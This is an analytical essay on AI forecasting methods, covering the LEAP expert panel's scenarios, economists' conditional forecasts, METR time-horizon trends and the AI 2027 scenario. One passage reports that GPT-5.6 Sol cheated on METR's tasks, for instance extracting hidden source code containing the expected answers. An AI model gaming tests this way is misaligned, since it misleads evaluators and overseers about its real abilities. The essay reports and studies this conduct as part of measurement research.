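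Leaving out probabilities may discourage departments from planning only for the most likely scenario, but departments can still ignore scenarios. In a case study in the 2026 report, the Department of Health and Social Care assumed high AI capability rather than varying it. It used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each to more extreme conditions, and left out both scenarios in which progress slows. It reasoned that advanced AI will exist in any case and that the real question is how the health system uses it.

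## The LEAP expert panel, with fixed AI scenarios and repeated forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that surveys forecasters, wrote three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. It has kept using the same scenarios in surveys that collect numerical forecasts, whereas the Government Office for Science gave its AI scenarios no probabilities and changed their scales between editions.

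The surveys go to the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The institute chose them as the kind of people a government would consult. Members of the public and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions. Respondents explain their answers in writing, and part of their pay depends on accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

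The institute plans to run a survey, called a wave, every month for at least three years and to start repeating old questions in the second year. The tenth wave closed in July 2026, 13 months after the launch.

### Three scenarios tied to the year 2025

The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, independent action and robotics. The table condenses the summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study of the American economy that uses the same scenarios.

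| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Can unload a dishwasher in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people do | Can help in any home or factory |

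The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if an AI system is as reliable as the professionals who did the task in 2025 and the computing costs no more than their 2025 pay.

Those dates largely keep the scenarios' meaning fixed. The meaning of the British capability scores changed as current AI did, but LEAP compares AI with human work in 2025, which won't change. If a panelist gives the rapid scenario a higher probability in 2027 than they did in 2025, they have probably changed their mind, because the definition of "rapid" is the same. The fixed wording also lets the institute compare economists' forecasts with engineers', since both groups judge the same three scenarios.

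Fixed wording doesn't control who answers. If sceptics leave the panel, the average forecast rises even though nobody has changed their mind, so the cleanest comparison uses only people who answered both times. People may also understand the same text differently.

### The first answers

In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress". It did not ask for the probability of each scenario. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

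Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to both the scenarios and this reading of the answers.

### How slow is the slow scenario?

Bouchard first objected that the slow scenario is already ambitious. In it, AI makes three-minute songs as good as a major label's, books a week's family holiday and matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", and cited users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who expected comparable household robots only in mid-2032. Respondents could not choose anything slower, and seeing so much progress labelled "slow" might push their estimates upward, an effect called anchoring.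 Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one of stagnation or modest improvement.

One of the report's authors replied in the comments, noting that forum posts by the institute's staff are not its official positions. The author argued that because respondents choose the scenario that fits best, the slow one also covers every slower future, and that the panel is sophisticated enough to understand this. The author also said that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Some people, according to the author, had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened.

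One reader thought the slow scenario was close to AGI, while others thought it described the present. Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". These readings differ partly because the scenario combines abilities that arrive at different times. According to the eighth wave's report, by May 2026 an AI model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours with 80% success. It must succeed half the time on even longer tasks, so the software part of the slow scenario may already be true, at least on test problems. These results don't show whether a robot can make coffee in an ordinary kitchen, which the scenario also covers.

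"AGI outright" is too strong for a scenario in which AI rarely solves difficult research problems and novels still need heavy rewriting. But Bouchard is right that LEAP has no scenario describing a stall. None of the 2026 scenarios in the British set describes one either. LEAP at least gives respondents who expect a stall an answer to choose, but we can't tell from the 28% how many experts expect a stall and how many expect the future the scenario describes.

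Nobody can tell from one version of a question how much anchoring affected the answers. Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The author replied that the gap had more to do with the difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities, which seems fair, since 28% is not a tiny probability. A better test would give half the panel a set of scenarios that includes stagnation and compare their answers with the other half's. The author said LEAP includes experiments on framing and the institute would publish more about them.

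### Why a share of votes is not a probability

Bouchard also objected to treating a predicted vote share as a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, a respondent who writes 23% for the rapid scenario is predicting that 23% of a panel will choose it, and the answer doesn't include how sure the respondent is.

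Suppose one hypothetical respondent is certain that progress will be uneven and that the panel will split 28% slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. Another expects the panel to be unanimous, with certainty, but doesn't know which scenario it will choose, and gives the three scenarios those same percentages as probabilities. If both report the average share they expect for each scenario, their answers are identical, but only the second respondent's are probabilities.

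The difference can be large. Let *p* be the probability that the world turns out to be clearly rapid. Suppose 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" in that world, and 15% would choose it in any other, because people disagree about what they see. The expected share is then

share = 0.80*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*)

and a share of 23% corresponds to a *p* of about 12%. With less disagreement among the panelists, *p* would be closer to 23%.

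The author defended the question as intersubjective resolution, in which the organisers score forecasters against the later judgement of a panel because no plain fact will settle the answer. This lets the institute reward accuracy on a question as vague as whether progress was rapid, which is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't turn the share of votes into a probability. The institute had accepted this point by 2 December 2025, after another forum writer, titotal, also raised it. Its report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

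The correction matters because using the figures as scenario weights, whether in Bayes' rule or in a weighted forecast, requires an assumption about how the panel will vote.

### The question the institute repeated

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Despite the title, it gives earlier answers for only one question, which is about AI's effect on society rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. The institute's summaries of the ninth and tenth waves report no repeated forecasts. None of the three summaries updates the 23% and 28% figures. The eighth wave also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, but its summary omits the result.

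The repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is the rise of humans. Respondents gave probabilities for the level AI will have reached by 2040. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026.

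| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The people, the wording and the target year were the same both times, and progress in AI can't change the impact of electricity, so the rise, though small, is good evidence that beliefs changed. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level. The shift was more visible in the level experts thought most probable, which was "technology of the century" for 38% of them in 2025 and 53% nine months later.

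Keeping a question fixed doesn't show why people changed their forecasts. They might have responded to new AI models or to one another's forecasts, which the institute shows them when it reports results.

### AGI dates and a forecast that was nearly out of date

The eighth wave also asked about AGI. The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same report gives a different definition, based on top human performance at the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so what the dates refer to is slightly unclear.)

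The median expert gave an 80% probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the condition. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

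Other questions used the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes with 80% success. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

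When the survey opened, the experts forecast fast growth for the rest of 2026. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling time of about 7 months. But their forecast for 2030 implies a sudden slowdown. The median expert expected an 8-hour horizon that year, and even reaching it at the start of the year would mean a doubling time of about 29 months from the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, which implies 10 to 20 months per doubling. The experts' pattern resembles the International Energy Agency's solar projections, which always showed fast growth stopping soon after publication. However, progress may slow after 2026, and respondents may not have checked their two answers against each other.

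### Using the scenarios as conditions

In the next two waves, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what would follow from the slow scenario and from the rapid one. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, from June and July. The table gives the median expert's answers.

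| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Conditional forecasts like these let two people compare their views of how rapid progress would affect malaria, even if one gives rapid progress a 2% chance and the other 60%. The slow scenario's unclear floor is a problem here too, because one respondent may take "if progress is slow" to mean the written scenario and another may take it to mean a complete stall.

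### The economics study

Karger and colleagues asked the same people for both scenario weights and conditional forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, using a questionnaire that took 8 hours on average. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The rapid weight is well below LEAP's 23%, but the respondents were different people, so the difference does not show that opinion had changed.

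The economists' median forecasts for the United States were as follows. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Recent value | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
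| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The economists' overall growth forecast was close to the recent average, even though they put a 61% probability on moderate or rapid progress. Their most common explanation was that economies take decades to absorb a new technology, as they did with electricity. Even under rapid progress, they expected growth no faster than in the boom after the Second World War, and unemployment of only 6% in 2030.

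Participation falls in every scenario because the population is ageing. To estimate the effect of AI, Karger and colleagues compared participation in 2050 under rapid progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The gap of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million people in today's population, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

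### Combining the weights with the forecasts

The study gives economists' forecasts of labour productivity under all three scenarios, so a reader can work out the weighted sum and compare it with the economists' overall forecast.

| | Weight | Yearly growth, 2030 | Yearly growth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
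| Weighted sum | | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Economists' own overall forecast | | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The last two rows should be close, but the weighted sums are higher. Some of the gap is probably statistical, because the weights are averages and the forecasts are medians, and the median answer to each question may come from a different economist. Some of it could be real inconsistency. Although Karger and colleagues checked each person's answers and invited people to correct contradictions, they found that between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers were incoherent when they fitted probability distributions to them, depending on the question and the year. In those cases, the overall forecast was too narrow to be consistent with the weight and the outcomes the same person had given the rapid scenario. A survey that asked only for overall forecasts would not have revealed this.

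Changing the weights makes little difference. If LEAP's shares of 28%, 49% and 23% replace the economists' weights, despite the doubts about what those shares measure, the weighted sum for 2030 rises from 2.4% to 2.5%. Giving rapid progress a probability of 100% would raise it only to 3.2%. Forecasts within a single scenario vary much more. For GDP growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts were 1% and 7%. The median forecast for the same scenario was 5.3% among AI professionals and 3.5% among economists.

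Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion by splitting the variance of the forecasts into parts. They find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that the disagreement was about the AI and not the economics.

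Their conclusion assumes that all the respondents pictured each scenario in much the same way. The argument over LEAP's slow scenario gives reason to doubt this. If one economist imagines a far more capable system than another when both read "rapid", their disagreement about AI will look like a disagreement about economics. In the discussion of Bouchard's post, another commenter suggested separately asking respondents what AI can do now, which would show how far their views differ before they start forecasting.

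## AI time horizons, projected from the latest trend

The time horizon was one of many questions in the LEAP surveys. Other forecasters base whole projections on it, starting from the best AI system's current horizon and extending its recent growth. This is the most heavily conditioned case so far. Unlike the IEA with solar power, these forecasters update the growth rate as well as the starting point, sometimes within weeks of a new model's release.

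METR measures time horizons, and other groups use the measurements in forecasts such as AI 2027. These groups usually assume that horizons will keep growing exponentially, and they estimate the growth rate from the data.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite it adopted in January 2026, has 228 tasks, and the longest take a person more than 20 hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If a task has no successful attempt, a researcher usually estimates its length.

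These testers start each task without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

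*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where METR chooses *h* and *β* to match the results. On a task of length *h* the chance is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a chance of 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/*β*)

METR estimates an *h* of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's estimates also imply a *β* of about 0.6, so the model's 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

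A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI system runs. Systems usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

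Finally, METR plots the logarithm of *h* against release date for the models that led the field when they came out, and fits a straight line, which implies a constant doubling time. With data up to March 2025, an exponential trend fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time shrinks as it grows.

### Doubling times by estimation window

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time in January using the enlarged suite and several starting years. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

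| Data since | Original suite (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Shorter windows give faster growth with either suite, so growth in horizons has probably sped up. But the differences between the two columns come from METR's changes to the tests. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

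Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had read the trend more cautiously a few months earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had seen a case for very fast progress that year, possibly reaching an 8-hour horizon by August, but concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. By January, a forecaster could cite a METR doubling time less than half the historical one.

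Part of that speed may come from the unit of measurement. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed most of the easy stretch during 2024, going from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to about 40 for o1. This would inflate the growth rate measured over any period that includes that year.

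Measuring growth only above 30 minutes avoids this problem. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of about 113 days. These are only two points, each with a wide margin of error, but they suggest that the speed-up was real and that a doubling time of 89 days overstates it.

### One model, projected to the end of 2027

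Opus 4.5 is a convenient starting point, because METR measured it just before its suite began to run out of hard enough tasks. From its release on 24 November 2025 to the end of 2027 is 767 days. With a doubling time of *D* days, the projected horizon is

320 minutes × 2^(767/*D*)

| Estimation window | Doubling time | Doublings | Horizon, end of 2027 | At 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.7 | 70 hours | Under two weeks |
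| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.9 | 310 hours | About eight weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 8.7 | 2,150 hours | About a year |

The longest projection is 31 times the shortest. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less than uncertainty about the growth rate. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of about four. That factor stays the same at any forecast distance, but an error in the growth rate compounds, as in Farmer and Lafond's error formula for technology costs.

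Other seemingly minor choices have large effects for the same reason. For the trend since 2024, using the original suite's doubling time of 109 days lowers the projection from 2,150 hours to about 700. For the trend since 2023, the ends of METR's confidence interval give projections of about 145 and 770 hours.

The disagreement looks smaller when expressed in dates. A 50% horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, would arrive in November 2026 at the fastest rate, April 2027 at the middle one and February 2028 at the slowest. A government that only needs to know whether to prepare within about two years might act the same way in all three cases, but a company deciding how many programmers to hire in 2027 might choose differently depending on the rate.

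### The first forecasts against the first results

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, published a forecast of AI time horizons for the end of that year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. She gave the recent trend only a little weight, as the post-2023 rate alone would have implied about 45 hours, above her 80th percentile.

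Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. That single result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and over so short a time the three doubling times give horizons of between 7 and 10 hours, all within that interval.

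METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who quotes him, wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. Cotra also knew how noisy the measurement was. Her change of mind may still have been right, but it needed support from other measures.

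### Evidence that the speed-up is real

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing several imperfect indicators instead of relying on one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into an index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

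These figures also give a rough estimate of the doubling time. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points means a doubling every 111 days. The index's slower rise before April 2024 means a doubling about every 230 days. Epoch's data support the speed-up, but they fit the 131-day rate better than the 89-day one.

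The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports a similar change for cybersecurity tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Its estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, and new models then exceeded both trends. Over two years, doubling every 8 months multiplies the time horizon by 8, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. A forecast based on the older 8-month estimate would have had the larger error. However, METR's task suite also includes cybersecurity, so its trend and the institute's are not fully independent.

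A forecaster would also trust a faster trend more if its cause were likely to last. One possible cause is the use of AI to develop AI. In November 2026, METR published a heavily redacted study of progress at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better ones). According to his summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate includes unreleased models, which do not appear in public trends.

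If this is right, even 131 days may be too slow for 2027. But Anthropic had METR remove some of the evidence that most influenced its conclusions, so outsiders cannot check those conclusions. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because help from AI could increase as the systems improve, while growth in spending cannot keep accelerating for long.

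### Few long tasks and a low bar for success

METR's suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the projected horizons of 310 and 2,150 hours are about 10 and 70 times as long as its longest tasks. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Critics object to the shorter tasks too. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of human testers, and that its tasks are unlike real work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ from real work, because a computer can mark every task, none involves working with other agents, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. Errors in the measured human completion times would mostly shift all the horizons up or down together. The artificial tasks are a more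 serious problem for projections, because AI might improve quickly at work with checkable answers and slowly at everything else.

The 50% threshold also makes AI agents look more useful than they would be in practice, since few employers would accept a worker who fails at half of what they attempt. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* in February that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, when the leading 50% horizons were several hours. METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, in which case a stricter threshold only delays each milestone. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, so the delay would be a little over three doublings, or about 14 months if horizons double every 131 days.

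OpenAI's internal data suggest that the two horizons need not grow together. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the share of real research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own in March and October. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation that treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fits METR's curve to each month's percentages.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
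|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's post-2023 trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are uncertain because they describe tasks far shorter than any in the data, and OpenAI's researchers may have given harder work to better agents. But after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at about 9. Horizons inferred from Epoch's index are more than thirty times as long.

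Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly misrepresent what AI can do and how fast it is improving. He is right about what AI can reliably do on real research. His claim about growth relies on the figures for 80% success, and OpenAI's figures for 50% success support the charts much better. A forecaster has to choose the success rate that matters for the decision before choosing a window.

### What happens if compute grows more slowly

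METR's trend line has no term for computing power. Extending it assumes that whatever raised horizons during the window, including growth in the computing power companies use to train and run their models, will keep raising them at the same pace. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects a noticeable slowing from 2027.

One reason to expect this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers could increase it very quickly at first because they had used so little. If it takes up 1% of the computing power for training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress that depended on the rapid early increases would therefore slow even if budgets kept growing. A window that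 starts in 2024 consists mostly of the years when large increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total.

A forecaster can accept both the recent trend and Ord's expectation. If the horizon doubles every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 207 days after that, it would be about 420 hours at the end of 2027, a fifth of the fastest projection and fairly close to the middle one.

A slowdown is hard to predict from the time horizons themselves. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential. Without a visible slowdown, small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. The IEA's record of forecasting solar power is a warning against assuming an early plateau, but it doesn't show that growth in AI will last as long as growth in solar has.

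### How the estimates change after publication

METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026. Its software had included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow. Because a strong model passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty exaggerated the model's horizon. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The doubling times from January are therefore probably a little too short.

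A 20% cut to the starting value delays a projection by about a third of a doubling time, or one to two months at these rates. The accompanying post by METR (2026) shows that other reasonable choices could matter more. The table gives the post's results for Opus 4.6, which was near the limit of what the suite could measure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
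| The same, with a perfect score on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, better performance produces a shorter horizon because a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which pushes the 50% point further out. The adjustment for errors in human times is included because the longest recorded times are probably overestimates. METR regards that adjustment as very uncertain. All five values are within the wide interval METR had already given, and METR names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its post.

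By June, METR could hardly give a number at all. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same way. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to a task. Its horizon depends on what counts as success:

- about 11 hours if METR treats cheating as failure, its normal rule (95% interval 5 to 40 hours);
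- about 71 hours if METR discards those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours);
- over 270 hours if METR counts them as successes.

METR considers none of these time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. Starting from Opus 4.5, a 207-day doubling time gives a horizon of about 11 hours in late June 2026, and an 89-day doubling time gives about 28 hours. Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is either 11 hours, which matches the slowest trend, or 270 hours, which is far above the fastest. If a forecaster restarted the projection from this model, using 11 hours instead of 270 would delay every later milestone by about 20 months, assuming a 131-day doubling time.

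The normal rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for a forecast of useful work because an employer gains nothing from a program that passes its tests by copying the answers. But it may underestimate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since replaced the tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents new evidence on public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker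 at judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support the exponential trend for work that a computer can check, but they give much less support to a projection about AI research as a whole, which includes deciding what to study.

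Longer tasks should make horizons above 16 hours easier to measure, but they also change the task suite for the second time in a year. The January update showed how much such a change can alter a doubling time. Forecasters can separate the effect of new tasks from real progress only by comparing results for models that METR has run on both suites. In January METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

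## AI 2027, a dated scenario and the forecasts revised around it

METR has changed its tasks twice in a year, so projections that start from its data have had to change too. *AI 2027*, a story about the near future of AI, draws partly on the same data, but its text has not changed since its five authors published it on 3 April 2025. Their forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, and in November 2026 they were back near the dates in the story. The case shows what the same people learned from a fixed scenario and from forecasts they kept revising.

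### How the authors built the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an earlier forecast of this kind more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) credit it in *AI 2027* with predicting American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though they admit it got many things wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, turned the draft into an engaging story.

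AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, a few months at a time. In mid-2025 the first AI agents are clumsy and few people use them. By the end of that year OpenBrain has a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. AI takes over all the company's programming around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year, and in one ending it wipes out humanity.

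Separate numerical forecasts support the narrative. One estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, partly by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. Another estimates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, so a month of work yields as much progress as 1.9 months without AI. The rapid pace of events in 2027 depends on this feedback, in which better AI speeds up the development of further improvements.

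### How likely its authors thought it was

The scenario's introduction calls it the authors' "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the authors, said more precisely that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. He said a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but a detailed one offers specific hypotheses. The scenario's timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

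When AI 2027 was published, its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, although most of them still put the single most likely date close to 2027 or 2028. The median can be later than the most likely date because AI might arrive decades after that date but can't arrive decades before it.

Writing a scenario step by step adds to the effect. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each of which most often takes two months but averages three because of occasional long delays. If every step is given its most common duration, the scenario spans 20 months, but the full sequence would take 30 months on average.

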